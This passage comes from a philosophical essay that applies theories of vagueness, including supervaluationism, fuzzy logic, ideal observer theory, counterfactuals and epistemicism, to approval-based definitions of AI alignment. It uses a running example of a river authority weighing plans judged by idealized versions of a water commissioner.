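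Counting is harder still when there are infinitely many evaluators. Suppose "a few hours" of reflection can mean anything from two hours to eight, and the commissioner approves a certain plan if she stops before four hours and rejects it otherwise. If the authority spreads the weight evenly over the hours, the plan's degree is 2/6, or 1/3. But each doubling of reflection time might matter equally, so that going from two hours to four makes as much difference as going from four to eight. If the authority spreads the weight evenly over those two doublings, the degree is 1/2. The definition doesn't determine which method to use. Williams is agnostic about whether there is a correct way to count in infinite cases, and he expects any claim that there is one to be controversial.

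When there are infinitely many admissible evaluators, an output can also have a degree of 1 without unanimous approval. Williams gives the example of a fair coin tossed infinitely many times. The probability that it lands tails at least once is 1, but it could still land heads every time. Likewise, if the commissioner would reject a plan only after reflecting for exactly three hours, evenly spread weights give the plan a degree of 1 even though one admissible evaluator rejects it. An authority that wants determinate approval should therefore ask for that rather than for a degree of 1.

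Some philosophers try to explain where the weights come from. Iacona and Iaquinto let a precisification be more or less admissible, depending on how well it fits the meanings of the words. An evaluator's weight would then depend on how well she fits the definition. This helps if someone who has reflected for three hours fits "a few hours" better than someone who has reflected for seven. It doesn't help us compare E1, who has better data, with E3, who has reflected longer, because the definition doesn't rank these improvements. Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from, and they propose deriving them from the relations between concepts in a conceptual space. That might work for colours, but nobody has a comparable space for the ways a water commissioner could be improved.

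The authority can still use conclusions that don't depend on the weights. However it weights the three evaluators, "A or B is approved" has degree 1 and "A and B are both approved" has degree 0. Plan A always scores at least as high as N, because everyone who approves N approves A. The reason to look for degrees was that A has more support than B, but A scores higher than B only on the assumption that E3 has less than half the total weight.

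### False precision

Marra traces a related complaint to Susan Haack, who wrote in 1979 that fuzzy logic imposes an artificial precision. People no longer have to decide whether a man is tall, but they must decide whether he is tall to degree 0.6 or 0.5. Keefe later asked what could determine that her coat is red to degree 0.322 and not 0.321. Once the authority has chosen three equally weighted evaluators, it can explain exactly why plan A gets 2/3, but it would be much harder to explain why a plan gets 0.322 when there are thousands of evaluators and no agreed weights.

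The logician Petr Hájek, whom Marra quotes, replies that fuzzy logic studies which inferences are sound and isn't a technique for working out the degrees of particular statements. Marra agrees that logic alone can't provide these degrees. He thinks the objection rests on confusing two questions. Mathematics can settle whether a logic can distinguish every degree from every other, but a theory of vagueness has to explain what fixes the degree of a particular statement. This answers the objection to fuzzy logic itself, but the authority still doesn't know what number to use.

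Another reply is that the exact numbers belong to the model and not to the thing it represents, just as a map may show a road as much wider than it really is. *Modelling vagueness* criticises defences of this kind, which dismiss awkward features of a theory as mere artefacts. They are especially weak if the authority plans to release every output that scores above 0.65, because the difference between 0.64 and 0.66 then determines whether an output is released.

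In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), Nicholas Smith combines degrees of truth with several equally good ways of assigning them, a view he calls fuzzy plurivaluationism. Fermüller (2010) explains in a review of the book that each acceptable interpretation of the language gives every statement an exact degree, but no single interpretation is the correct one. So there is no fact that a coat is red to degree 0.322, because it has that degree on some interpretations and other degrees on others.

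For the river basin, each acceptable set of weights could count as one interpretation. If any weights between 1/5 and 3/5 are acceptable, plan A's degree can be anything from 2/5 to 4/5, and B's anything from 1/5 to 3/5. "A or B is approved" still has degree 1 on every interpretation. But Smith uses the fuzzy rules for compounds, under which the degree of "A or B is approved" would range from 1/2 to 4/5.

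Smith's theory may suit evaluators even better if the degrees are strengths of approval. He thinks a theory of vagueness has to solve two problems. The location problem is that nothing seems to fix where a boundary lies, and the jolt problem is that a sharp boundary makes a sudden difference between things that are nearly alike. Having several evaluators helps with location, since each may draw the boundary in a different place. But E1, taken alone, still approves P40 and rejects P41, which pays farms only one percentage point less. Suppose instead that her rating falls steadily, from 1 for P0 to 0.5 for P40 and 0 for P80. P41 then gets 0.4875, and the jolt is gone. On this version, each evaluator's ratings form one interpretation. The authority keeps the three sets of ratings separate, so it can still distinguish plan Q, which everyone mildly approves, from plan R, which E3 rejects outright.

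### A release threshold brings back a sharp line

The authority must still decide which plans to release. If it follows E1 and releases every plan she rates at 0.5 or more, it draws the kind of sharp line that degrees were supposed to eliminate. It releases P40 and withholds P41, although her ratings of them differ by only 0.0125.

Smith's logic contains a similar line. A statement can serve as a premise if its degree is above 0.5, and a person may assert it if its degree is at least 0.5. The degree of a contradiction is never above 0.5 and that of excluded middle is never below it, so for an ordinary language the valid inferences are those of classical logic. Williams objects that the logic and the degrees then support different levels of confidence. "Plan A is approved or plan A is not approved" is a logical truth, so it seems to deserve full confidence. But if plan A is approved to degree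 exactly 0.5, the whole statement also has a degree of only 0.5, and Smith thinks confidence should match degree.

A defender of degrees can reply that a release threshold is a policy. The authority has to stop somewhere, and by withholding P41 it doesn't claim that P41 differs much from P40. It also loses little by drawing the line one step too early or too late, since neighbouring plans are similar. This reply is reasonable for a series of plans that changes gradually, but less convincing for plans A and B, which are nothing like each other. It also means that the authority's choice of threshold, rather than the definition of alignment, determines which plans are released.

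Choosing a threshold also brings back the earlier difficulties. A threshold on the share of evaluators is a quota rule, so it has to be high enough to avoid the contradictions that arose over plan F. Choosing the output with the highest expected approval avoids a fixed threshold but still requires a decision about the weights. If several sets of weights are acceptable, a threshold may not determine which outputs pass. Suppose the authority releases every plan whose degree is above 1/2. Plan A passes if E3 has less than half the total weight and fails otherwise. If weights can range from 1/5 to 3/5, plan A passes on some acceptable interpretations and fails on others, so whether it meets the threshold is itself indeterminate.

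## Which evaluators count as admissible?

An authority can change a plan's status without altering the plan, by changing which evaluators count as admissible. The table shows the effect in the river basin. Its last row adds a fourth evaluator who has come to think that nobody may plan fifty years of other people's lives, so she approves only option N, which is to withhold every plan.

| Admissible evaluators | Determinately approved | Determinately disapproved | Indeterminate |
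|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A, C | B, D, N | none |
| E3 | B, C | A, D, N | none |
| E1, E2 | A, C | B, D | N |
| E1, E2, E3 | C | D | A, B, N |
| E1, E2, E3 and the fourth | none | D | A, B, C, N |

With a single evaluator there are no gaps, but E1 and E3 give opposite answers about plans A and B, so the verdict depends on which evaluator is chosen. As the set grows, fewer outputs keep unanimous approval. If each evaluator independently had a 1% chance of rejecting a good plan, the probability that all of them approve it would be 97% for three evaluators, 37% for a hundred, and 0.004% for a thousand. Versions of one commissioner would probably agree more often than that. Degrees of approval also depend on the set, since somebody has to decide which evaluators get any weight.

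### Ideal observers who disagree

Moral philosophers faced this question long before anyone tried to define alignment. According to *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, the best-known twentieth-century proponent of ideal-observer theory was Roderick Firth. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he analysed moral statements as claims about how any ideal observer would react to something. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine them all. She has no personal stake or attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Her knowledge has to be non-moral because it would be circular to define rightness by appeal to someone who already knew what was right.

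Firth described one kind of observer for everybody, so on his theory the truth of a moral statement doesn't depend on who makes it. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on the grounds that it lets people with opposite moral opinions genuinely disagree, instead of each describing their own attitudes. But the word "any" in his formula means that ideal observers must be unanimous for a moral statement to be true. If two of them react differently to an act, "the act is right" and "the act is wrong" are both false. A supervaluationist would call both statements neither true nor false.

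Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two people could have all of Firth's traits and still react differently. He had studied the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona, where children played so roughly with captive birds that the birds seldom lived long. Brandt found that the Hopi tolerated this more than his own society would, and he saw no difference in factual beliefs, such as whether birds feel pain, that explained it. Requiring the observer to be "otherwise normal" doesn't help, because normal people grow up in different societies.

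Requiring more traits might make evaluators agree, but philosophers disagree about which traits to require. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the judge must be passionate, partly because passion motivates action. Campbell (2018) wants a spectator who is informed, rational and benevolent, with as few other traits as possible. Adding traits until the judges agree can also settle the moral question in advance. For example, if a river authority admitted only evaluators with a special concern for flooded farms, that restriction would determine its compensation policy.

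Two other philosophers questioned whether one person could be fully informed. David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person can know what some lives are like only by living them, and that some of these experiences exclude others. For example, nobody can experience the life of an Amish woman who doesn't know what other lives are open to her while remembering those lives. If the judge lived the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all her memories at the end, it is unclear how she would react to them or from whose point of view she would compare them. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that how a person judges a life depends on her character, and that the traits she needs to appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another.

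If Sobel and Rosati are right, "the fully informed commissioner" may describe nobody. The set of admissible evaluators would then be empty, so "every admissible evaluator approves this plan" and "every admissible evaluator rejects this plan" would both be trivially true of every plan, including D. An authority could avoid this by asking for a commissioner who is as well informed as one person can be, but there may be many such commissioners, each with experiences that the others lack.

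David Lewis accepted some relativity about value. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if "we" would be disposed to want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. "We" may mean all of humanity or only the speaker and people like him, and different groups may have different dispositions. Lewis allowed that, strictly speaking, nothing may meet every condition people associate with the word "value", but he thought the word could apply loosely to whatever came close enough.

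In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith relied instead on convergence. He argued that when people say there is a reason to do something, they presuppose that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same thing done in those circumstances. He was encouraged by past cases in which argument had ended entrenched moral disagreements. If fully rational people would converge, admitting many evaluators creates no indeterminacy as long as all of them are fully rational. If they would not, then on his account there are no such reasons, and an approval-based definition built the same way would give no answer about plan A.

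### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied idealization to all of humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI should start by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. He did not expect these idealized people to agree about everything, and he introduced three rough measures of what could go wrong.

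*Spread* is high when a person's extrapolated wishes could turn out in several ways, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now, and ranges from wishes he would readily agree with once he heard the explanation to wishes he would find incomprehensible.

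High spread may indicate a split between equally good extrapolations, but Yudkowsky also counts as spread cases where the outcome is fixed and merely unknown or too hard to compute. High spread alone therefore doesn't show that an answer is missing. The logics of vagueness leave out distance. A supervaluationist gives every admissible evaluator the same veto, whether that evaluator is the commissioner after a week's reading or a being the commissioner couldn't understand.

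Under Yudkowsky's rule for combining people's wishes, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also thought that distance and spread should weaken a recommendation faster than they weaken a warning. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he thought this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In the river basin, such a rule would give serious weight to E3's objection to plan A, because she has reflected the longest, but less to her lone support for plan B. If spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

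By the time he finished the essay, Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules. He worried that demanding so much agreement would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, and he moved the rules to a list of features that humanity might choose later. He hoped the process could improve its own definition of what people would want. But he conceded that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and said this would be fine as long as the result was a nice place to live. That reply depends on a standard of niceness that doesn't come from any one of the endpoints.

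Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, has the AI act to the extent that most extrapolated people would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. A comment on the forum post *CEV* argues that agreement gets harder the further people are extrapolated, and suggests combining humanity's present wishes first and then extrapolating the result. This would leave one set of wishes to extrapolate instead of billions, but there would still be several ways to do it.

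### Choosing the idealization

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks what could make one idealization the right one. He discusses the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after idealization, but an approval-based definition has the same structure.

He imagines a robot whose program has a slot for its goal, "maximize paperclips". Engineers could make the robot cleverer and better informed without changing the slot. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs that idealization is supposed to turn into coherent values. So it doesn't help to require that the process leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view her values are whatever the process produces.

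Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will think it showed her something important. A "fully informed" version of her has presumably read it, but Carlsmith finds nothing that settles whether she should have. He also imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe would give up a world of happy puppies for patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and he can't explain why in terms Carlsmith understands.

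The facts alone may not be enough to determine an idealization, since people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. Carlsmith next considers letting the person's present preferences decide how to improve her. But these preferences may conflict, and if they are always final, she can never be wrong about them. If her improved self decides instead, the procedure is circular, and almost any process can pass the test. For example, someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. There is also no obvious point at which to stop idealizing. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, one can always ask why not a hundred copies or a billion years. Carlsmith compares this to a contest to name the largest number.

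One of Carlsmith's replies is to tolerate the disagreement. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to eat bricks or torture cats, so doing either would be a mistake whichever self he listened to. This amounts to determinate disapproval, and it would rule out plan D in the same way. But the reply depends on which selves count as plausible. A blow to the head could produce a version of him who eats bricks, and he has to use his own judgement to exclude that version. He ends by treating his idealized selves as candidate advisers and says that it is up to him which to heed. On that view, the river authority's choice of evaluators would be part of its decision about the plans.

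### What she would have approved

Suppose the authority defines its evaluator exactly, as the commissioner after she has read all 400 reports on the basin. The real commissioner hasn't read them, so the evaluator approves whatever she would approve if she had. Her verdict might depend on whether she began with the reports on flooded farms or the ones on drought, and neither order need be closer to how things actually are.

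Counterfactuals are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. In 1968 Robert Stalnaker proposed that "if P had been so, Q would have been so" is true if Q holds in the possible world most similar to ours where P holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. But several worlds may tie for most similar. For example, if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian. In a 1981 paper, Stalnaker handled ties with van Fraassen's supervaluations. A counterfactual is then true if it holds whichever tied world one selects, false if it fails for all of them, and otherwise neither.

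Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), did not assume that there is a single closest world. On his account, when several worlds tie, the counterfactual is true if Q holds in all of them and false otherwise. Suppose E1, E2 and E3 are the commissioner in three equally close worlds where she has read all the reports. The two accounts then give these results:

| If she had read the reports | Stalnaker | Lewis |
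|---|---|---|
| she would have approved C | true | true |
| she would have approved A | neither | false |
| she would have rejected A | neither | false |
| she would have approved A, or she would have rejected A (two counterfactuals joined by "or") | true | false |
| she would have approved at least one of A and B | true | true |

On Lewis's account, "she would have approved A" is false, so plan A is not aligned and the gap disappears. Firth's formula about "any" ideal observer gives the same result. "She would have rejected A" is also false, so the authority still shouldn't record A as rejected.

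But the gap may return, because Lewis accepted that similarity between worlds is vague. If it is unclear whether the world with E3 is as close as the other two, it is also unclear whether "she would have approved A" is true.

Closeness also causes trouble for definitions that demand a lot of improvement, such as those with the condition "if she had reflected for more than a month". There is no shortest time longer than a month, so there may be no closest world. Lewis's full rule allows for this by requiring only that some world where she reflects for more than a month and approves the plan be closer than any world where she reflects for more than a month and doesn't. If worlds with shorter reflection count as closer, the result depends on her verdict just after the month ends, even if she would reverse it a week later. A definition meant to capture the results of long reflection therefore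 has to state how long the reflection lasts.

### From three hours to forty

The permitted length of deliberation is vague if the definition uses a phrase like "a few hours". A commissioner who has thought for three hours is then clearly admissible, and one who has thought for forty clearly isn't. One extra minute doesn't seem to matter, but if it never does, adding 2,220 of them one at a time makes the forty-hour commissioner admissible too. Improving an overseer in small steps, as Christiano suggests, carries a similar risk if each version needs only the approval of the one before. The last version could be one that the first wouldn't have trusted.

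As in the compensation series, a supervaluationist says that the last admissible minute varies from one precisification to another. Suppose this limit could be anywhere from six to twelve hours, and the commissioner would approve a plan W if she thought for up to nine hours but reject it if she thought for longer. With a limit of eight hours, every admissible evaluator approves W, so it is determinately approved. With a limit of ten hours, some approve W and others reject it, so its approval is indeterminate. It is therefore indeterminate whether W is determinately approved.

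This is higher-order vagueness, or vagueness about which cases are borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which lies between day and night but has no clear beginning. Adding a middle category, or any finite number of them, only moves the problem, because there is no more reason to expect an exact boundary between day and twilight than between day and night. The six-hour and twelve-hour limits for W are open to the same objection.

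Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Critics of the idea point out that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people also avoid repeating "million" or "know" because the repetition is confusing, though still meaningful. With plan W, the problem arises even if nobody uses the word "borderline", because it comes from the vague description of the judge.

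### Can "admissible" stay vague?

Keefe accepts that "admissible" is vague, so she holds that the metalanguage, the language in which supervaluationists state their theory, is vague too. "W is determinately approved if and only if every admissible evaluator approves it" can still be correct, just as "a bachelor is an unmarried man" can be correct although "man" is vague. Sometimes neither side of the definition will be definitely true or definitely false.

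Critics find this unsatisfying because the theory explains vagueness with another vague word. One could apply supervaluations to "admissible" by considering every acceptable way of making it precise, but "acceptable" is vague too, and the explanation never reaches a fully precise language. Keefe doesn't think it has to. Her reply is enough for plan C if every evaluator who might count as admissible approves the plan, but it gives the authority no answer about W.

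Another approach uses an accessibility relation, which specifies which evaluators are admissible from each evaluator's standpoint. A statement is determinately true for an evaluator if it is true for everyone accessible from her. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, describes a similar approach of Williamson's, in which a statement is clearly true in a world if it is true in every world within a fixed distance. For the commissioner, the distance between two evaluators could be the difference in how long they have thought, with evaluators accessible from each other if that difference is at most two hours.

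| Statement about plan W | True for evaluators who have thought for |
|---|---|
| W is approved | up to 9 hours |
| W is determinately approved | up to 7 hours |
| W is determinately determinately approved | up to 5 hours |
| the same, with three "determinatelys" | up to 3 hours |
| the same, with four "determinatelys" | up to 1 hour |

For the commissioner who has thought for three hours, the first four statements are true and the fifth is false. When the set of evaluators is fixed and exact, a second "determinately" adds nothing. Here each additional "determinately" makes the statement stronger, because accessibility isn't transitive. The five-hour evaluator is accessible from the three-hour one, and the seven-hour evaluator from the five-hour one, but the seven-hour evaluator isn't accessible from the three-hour one.

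If a cautious authority required a plan to stay approved however many times the authority added "determinately", the plan would need the approval of evaluators whom everyone agrees to exclude, and few plans would pass. Starting from three hours, for example, nineteen repetitions at two hours each lead to an evaluator who has thought for 41 hours. The authority would therefore have to choose a number of repetitions, in addition to the exact distance of two hours it has already chosen.

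### Reports that depend on the reporter's state

Halpern obtains these layers differently, by separating the facts from the state of the person who reports on them. He imagines a robot that tastes coffee and measures sugar in units of ten grains. Its error is up to four grains, so a cup with 16 grains may give a reading of 1 or 2. If the robot calls a cup sweet whenever the reading is at least 2, it will sometimes call the 16-grain cup sweet and sometimes not, although the coffee hasn't changed.

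In Halpern's logic, a statement is definitely true if it is true in every state the reporter could be in, given the facts. She reports a statement if it is true in every plausible situation that fits her present state. With the rule just given for "sweet", these definitions have the following results.

- The robot definitely reports that a cup is sweet if it contains at least 24 grains, since the reading is then always 2 or more.
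- It definitely reports that it would definitely report the cup as sweet only from 34 grains. With 33 grains the reading may be 2, which also fits a 16-grain cup.
- One more layer of the same kind requires 44 grains.

Repeating "definitely" on its own adds nothing in this logic. Halpern argues that higher-order vagueness comes from alternating "definitely" with "reports". On that reading, the robot's results are an exact example.

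Halpern also applies the model to the sorites paradox. Someone asked repeatedly whether a shrinking pile of sand is still a heap will eventually say no, but when she says it may depend on her state, including how many times she has already answered. Halpern suspects that people accept "one grain makes no difference" because they imagine being asked for the first time. If they had just called the pile a heap, they probably wouldn't change their minds over one grain.

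The commissioner's state could matter in the same way. If the authority starts its questions about the compensation series at P0 and moves to less generous plans, she may stop approving at P40, but if it starts at P100 and works back, she may reject everything until P30. The description "the improved commissioner" fits her in both states. An authority that simulated her once would learn her verdict in one state, but not whether she would have approved the plan in the others.

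Testing her in many states would help, but the authority would still have to decide which states to include. Halpern takes the possible states as given, and the basic form of his model assumes that the reporter always answers yes or no. He notes that she can also be allowed to answer "I'm not prepared to say", but the question is then when she would first say it.

### Drawing a line by decision

The authority could stipulate that the commissioner thinks for three to eight hours, reads the reports in order of publication and judges no other plan that day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show why a stipulation is not a discovery. If somebody cuts one head off a two-headed man, it is unclear whether he has decapitated him. A speaker can declare that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but he has then changed the subject to something that only sounds like decapitation.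 Likewise, stipulating "three to eight hours" doesn't reveal what "a few hours" meant all along.

But the authority needs a standard it can apply, not an account of what the phrase meant. According to the encyclopedia, people judge precise replacements for vague terms by how simple and fruitful they are and how much existing usage they preserve. A range of three to eight hours does reasonably well on these measures, since it admits the three-hour commissioner and excludes the forty-hour one.

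The rule also makes W determinately approved, whereas an upper limit of ten hours would leave W indeterminate. Officials who wanted W could therefore get it approved by choosing the limit after seeing the plan, so the authority should fix the limit before any plans arrive.

A time limit doesn't settle the disagreement between E1, E2 and E3, because they can't be ranked on a single scale. To exclude one of them, the authority would have to decide whether better information, more careful reasoning or longer reflection matters most in an evaluator.

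## Is the answer missing, or only unknown?

Epistemicists hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) is the best-known defence of this view. Applied to "the improved commissioner", it suggests that one of E1, E2 and E3 is the right evaluator, and so the river authority is not free to choose between them, even though the definition doesn't rank them. If the right evaluator is E3, plan A is not aligned, and an authority that releases it because E1 and E2 approve has made a mistake that it can never discover.

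### Why nobody could find the boundary

Williamson explains this ignorance by saying that knowledge requires a margin for error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone knows that a person is a child only if that person would still be a child one day later. Otherwise, the belief is true only by luck. The boundary of "child" depends on how very many people use the word, and Williamson thinks its position is as unpredictable as the weather in the distant future.

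This explanation works well for "a few hours" of reflection. Suppose the phrase stops applying at exactly 8 hours and 12 minutes. Someone who believes that 8 hours and 11 minutes counts is right. But if people had used the phrase very slightly differently, she would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

It is harder to see what could make E1 the right evaluator. People talk about "a few hours" every day, but hardly anyone has had to choose between better data and longer reflection when describing an improved water commissioner. According to the encyclopedia, Williamson thinks a statement is false if nothing makes it true. By that rule, "E1 is the improved commissioner" might be false, and so might the same statement about E2 and E3. If all three are false, the definition picks out no evaluator, and even plan C loses its approval.

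An epistemicist could avoid this result by letting the hidden boundary enclose several evaluators and requiring all of them to approve. If E1, E2 and E3 are all inside the boundary, plan A is not aligned. The authority then does not know which other evaluators are inside.

Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On ‘the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd’*, raise a different worry. If word meanings shift slightly all the time, as Williamson's explanation allows, a word might change its meaning between an argument's premises and its conclusion. Any argument that looks valid could then contain an undetectable equivocation, so epistemicists would have kept classical logic but made it much less useful.

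### Williamson's argument against gaps

Williamson also argues that the alternative is worse, because nobody can consistently say that a statement is neither true nor false. Let P be "plan A is approved". Pelletier and Stainton set out his argument in these steps:

1. Suppose there is a gap, so that neither "P" nor "not P" is true.
2. "P" is true exactly if P, and "not P" is true exactly if not P.
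3. Using step 2 to remove the word "true" from step 1 gives "it is not the case that P or not P".
4. It follows that not P, and also that not not P.

Step 4 is a contradiction. It is a contradiction even in intuitionistic logic, which doesn't accept excluded middle as a law.

Supervaluationists who identify truth with supertruth reply that step 2 is wrong. The river basin shows how it fails:

| Statement | On E1 | On E2 | On E3 |
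|---|---|---|---|
| P | true | true | false |
| "P" is supertrue | false | false | false |
| "P" is supertrue exactly if P | false | false | true |
| "Not P" is supertrue exactly if not P | true | true | false |

Neither half of step 2 holds on every evaluator. The two halves together are superfalse because one of them fails on each evaluator, so the contradiction does not follow. This approach has the drawback Roberts objected to, which he avoids by keeping step 2 and giving up the gap.

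A defender of partial predicates can also reject step 2. Suppose there is only one commissioner and she is silent on plan A. P is then undefined, but "'P' is true" is false, because P is definitely not true. Pelletier and Stainton accept the inference from "'P' is true" to P, but deny that "if P, then 'P' is true" holds when P is undefined.

They also point out that "not" can mean two things. In Kleene's tables, "not P" is undefined whenever P is. But "not P" can also mean that P has some status other than true, which makes "not P" true when P is undefined. With this second meaning, one of "P" and "not P" is always true, so someone who believes in a third status never has to assert step 1. The authority needs both meanings, because a silent commissioner hasn't approved plan A but hasn't rejected it either.

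Anyone who thinks, like Soames, that "true" is itself a partial predicate has a third reply. On this view, "'P' is true" is also undefined, and so is step 1. Someone who holds it won't call P true or false, but she won't assert that P is neither, so she doesn't accept the first step of Williamson's argument. This means she also can't report the commissioner's silence by saying that P is neither true nor false.

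Williamson later concluded that either classical logic fails, the principle in step 2 fails, or vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Iacona, in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing*, quotes this conclusion and argues that we can plausibly keep both the logic and the principle without accepting that vagueness is ignorance. Rumfitt, in *Bivalence and Determinacy*, traces an argument for bivalence to Aristotle and finds that it covers only determinate statements, those that say one thing. "The improved commissioner would approve plan A" arguably says three things, one about each evaluator. If so, the authority can resist the argument without believing in a hidden right evaluator.

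However, one can reject epistemicism without accepting gaps, as the chapter *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* does. It calls a case definite if, when two verdicts on it conflict, at least one must involve some intellectual shortcoming. In a borderline case, both verdicts can be faultless. This fairly describes E1 and E3's disagreement about plan A.

### Vagueness in AI design

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) uses theories of vagueness to classify approaches to building AI. It argues that what makes a system safe is vague, and that each existing approach deals with only part of the problem. The first three columns below follow the paper's classification, and the last applies it to plan A.

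| View of vagueness | Attitude to values | Preferred feedback | What it implies for plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | a right ranking exists but is not fully known | learning people's preferences | one verdict is right, so keep studying the commissioner |
| Ontic incomparabilism | values are too varied for any single scheme | refusal | no evaluator is privileged, so people may reject the definition itself |
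| Semantic indeterminism | meanings depend on what a community agrees | equitable outcomes | the verdict depends on which reading of "improved" a community adopts |

"Ontic" means the limits lie in the world, not just in language or knowledge. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with critics who want to stop certain uses of AI, such as facial recognition. They connect semantic indeterminism with fairness research, which has produced many competing definitions of bias.

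Dobbe and colleagues think none of these approaches is enough. Preference learning works badly when people's behaviour is hard to observe, or when observing it would amount to surveillance. It is unclear how refusal alone could lead to something better. Choosing a definition of fairness leaves designers and the people affected to sort out whatever the definition omits. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to combine these kinds of feedback and give people a way to dissent. In the river basin, this could mean letting downstream farmers challenge the choice of evaluators as well as the plans.

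Dobbe and colleagues' classification is loose. They say that, for an epistemicist, more information may help locate a boundary, but Williamson's explanation rules that out for vague boundaries. Preference learning fits ordinary ignorance about the commissioner much better, since a researcher who infers her preferences from her choices doesn't have to believe that "heap" has a hidden cut-off. Their account of semantic indeterminism is also narrower than supervaluationism. It concentrates on communities that define a word differently, but a single community whose members all use "a few hours" in the same way still has borderline cases.

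### Plans that are neither better nor worse nor equal

Dobbe and colleagues take the term "hard choices" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, although she developed it for a single person or authority and they apply it to groups with conflicting interests. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, gives the example of choosing between careers as a commercial lawyer and a philosopher. Neither career is better and they aren't equally good, but they can still be compared, and Chang calls such options "on a par".

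The small-improvement argument is the usual reason for denying that the options are equal. Suppose the commissioner knows everything relevant about plans A and B and judges that neither is better overall. Plan A+ is A with the misprint corrected, so it is slightly better than A. If A and B were exactly equal, A+ would have to be better than B. But correcting one misprint doesn't seem enough to settle such a hard choice. So A isn't better than B, worse than B or equal to it.

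Chang argues against concluding that the two plans are incomparable. She starts with a version of A so bad that it is clearly worse than B, and therefore comparable with it. One small improvement shouldn't make a comparable plan incomparable, so she reasons that we can repeat such improvements until we reach A, which must then be comparable with B too. This argument needs caution because the premise that one small improvement never makes the difference closely resembles the premise of a sorites paradox.

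In 1997, John Broome argued instead that it is vague which option is better in such cases. For example, plan A might have versions numbered from 0 to 100, each slightly better than the one before, with version 0 clearly worse than B and version 100 clearly better.

1. Suppose there is a middle zone in which it is false that either plan is better, and suppose its upper edge is vague.
2. Near that edge there is a version, say 70, for which it is false that B is better, but indeterminate whether version 70 is better.
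3. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that if it is false that B is better than version 70, and not false that version 70 is better than B, then version 70 is better than B.
4. So it isn't indeterminate whether version 70 is better, which contradicts step 2.

The zone therefore can't have a vague edge. Since "better" is vague, Broome concludes that there is no such zone, only a range of versions for which it is indeterminate which plan is better.

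The argument depends heavily on the collapsing principle, which *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) calls dubious. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, describes a formal model in which vague comparisons and real incommensurability coexist. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues without it that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases.

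In the river basin example, E1 approves A and rejects B, so presumably she ranks A higher and E3 ranks B higher. After the correction, E1 still ranks A+ above B, and E3 still ranks it below. It remains indeterminate which plan is better, even though each evaluator has a complete ranking. The small-improvement argument therefore doesn't establish parity when several evaluators are admissible.

If A and B really are on a par, no further fact about their merits would settle the authority's choice. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view that people choosing between such options either commit or drift. Someone who commits to a life with Harry makes him a better partner for her than Tom or Dick, but someone who drifts into living with him does not. E1 and E3 might then be versions of the commissioner who have committed to different things, such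 as reliable irrigation and fair treatment of flooded farms. Studying the plans for longer wouldn't show which commitment she ought to make.

Chang thinks that machines can't make such commitments, but in *Human in the Loop!* she welcomes their help even with decisions about taxes, healthcare and war. On her view, an AI could show the commissioner that A and B are on a par, but it couldn't commit her to either.

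### Settling the question by proposal

MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, doubts that people who apply vague words are describing a fact. He imagines a new worker in an apple-sorting plant. The supervisor holds up an apple and says that it is large. The worker can already see that it is 84 mm across, so he learns only how to use the word "large" in the plant. By agreeing, he adopts a policy of calling apples of 84 mm or more "large", and leaves open what to call one of 83 mm.

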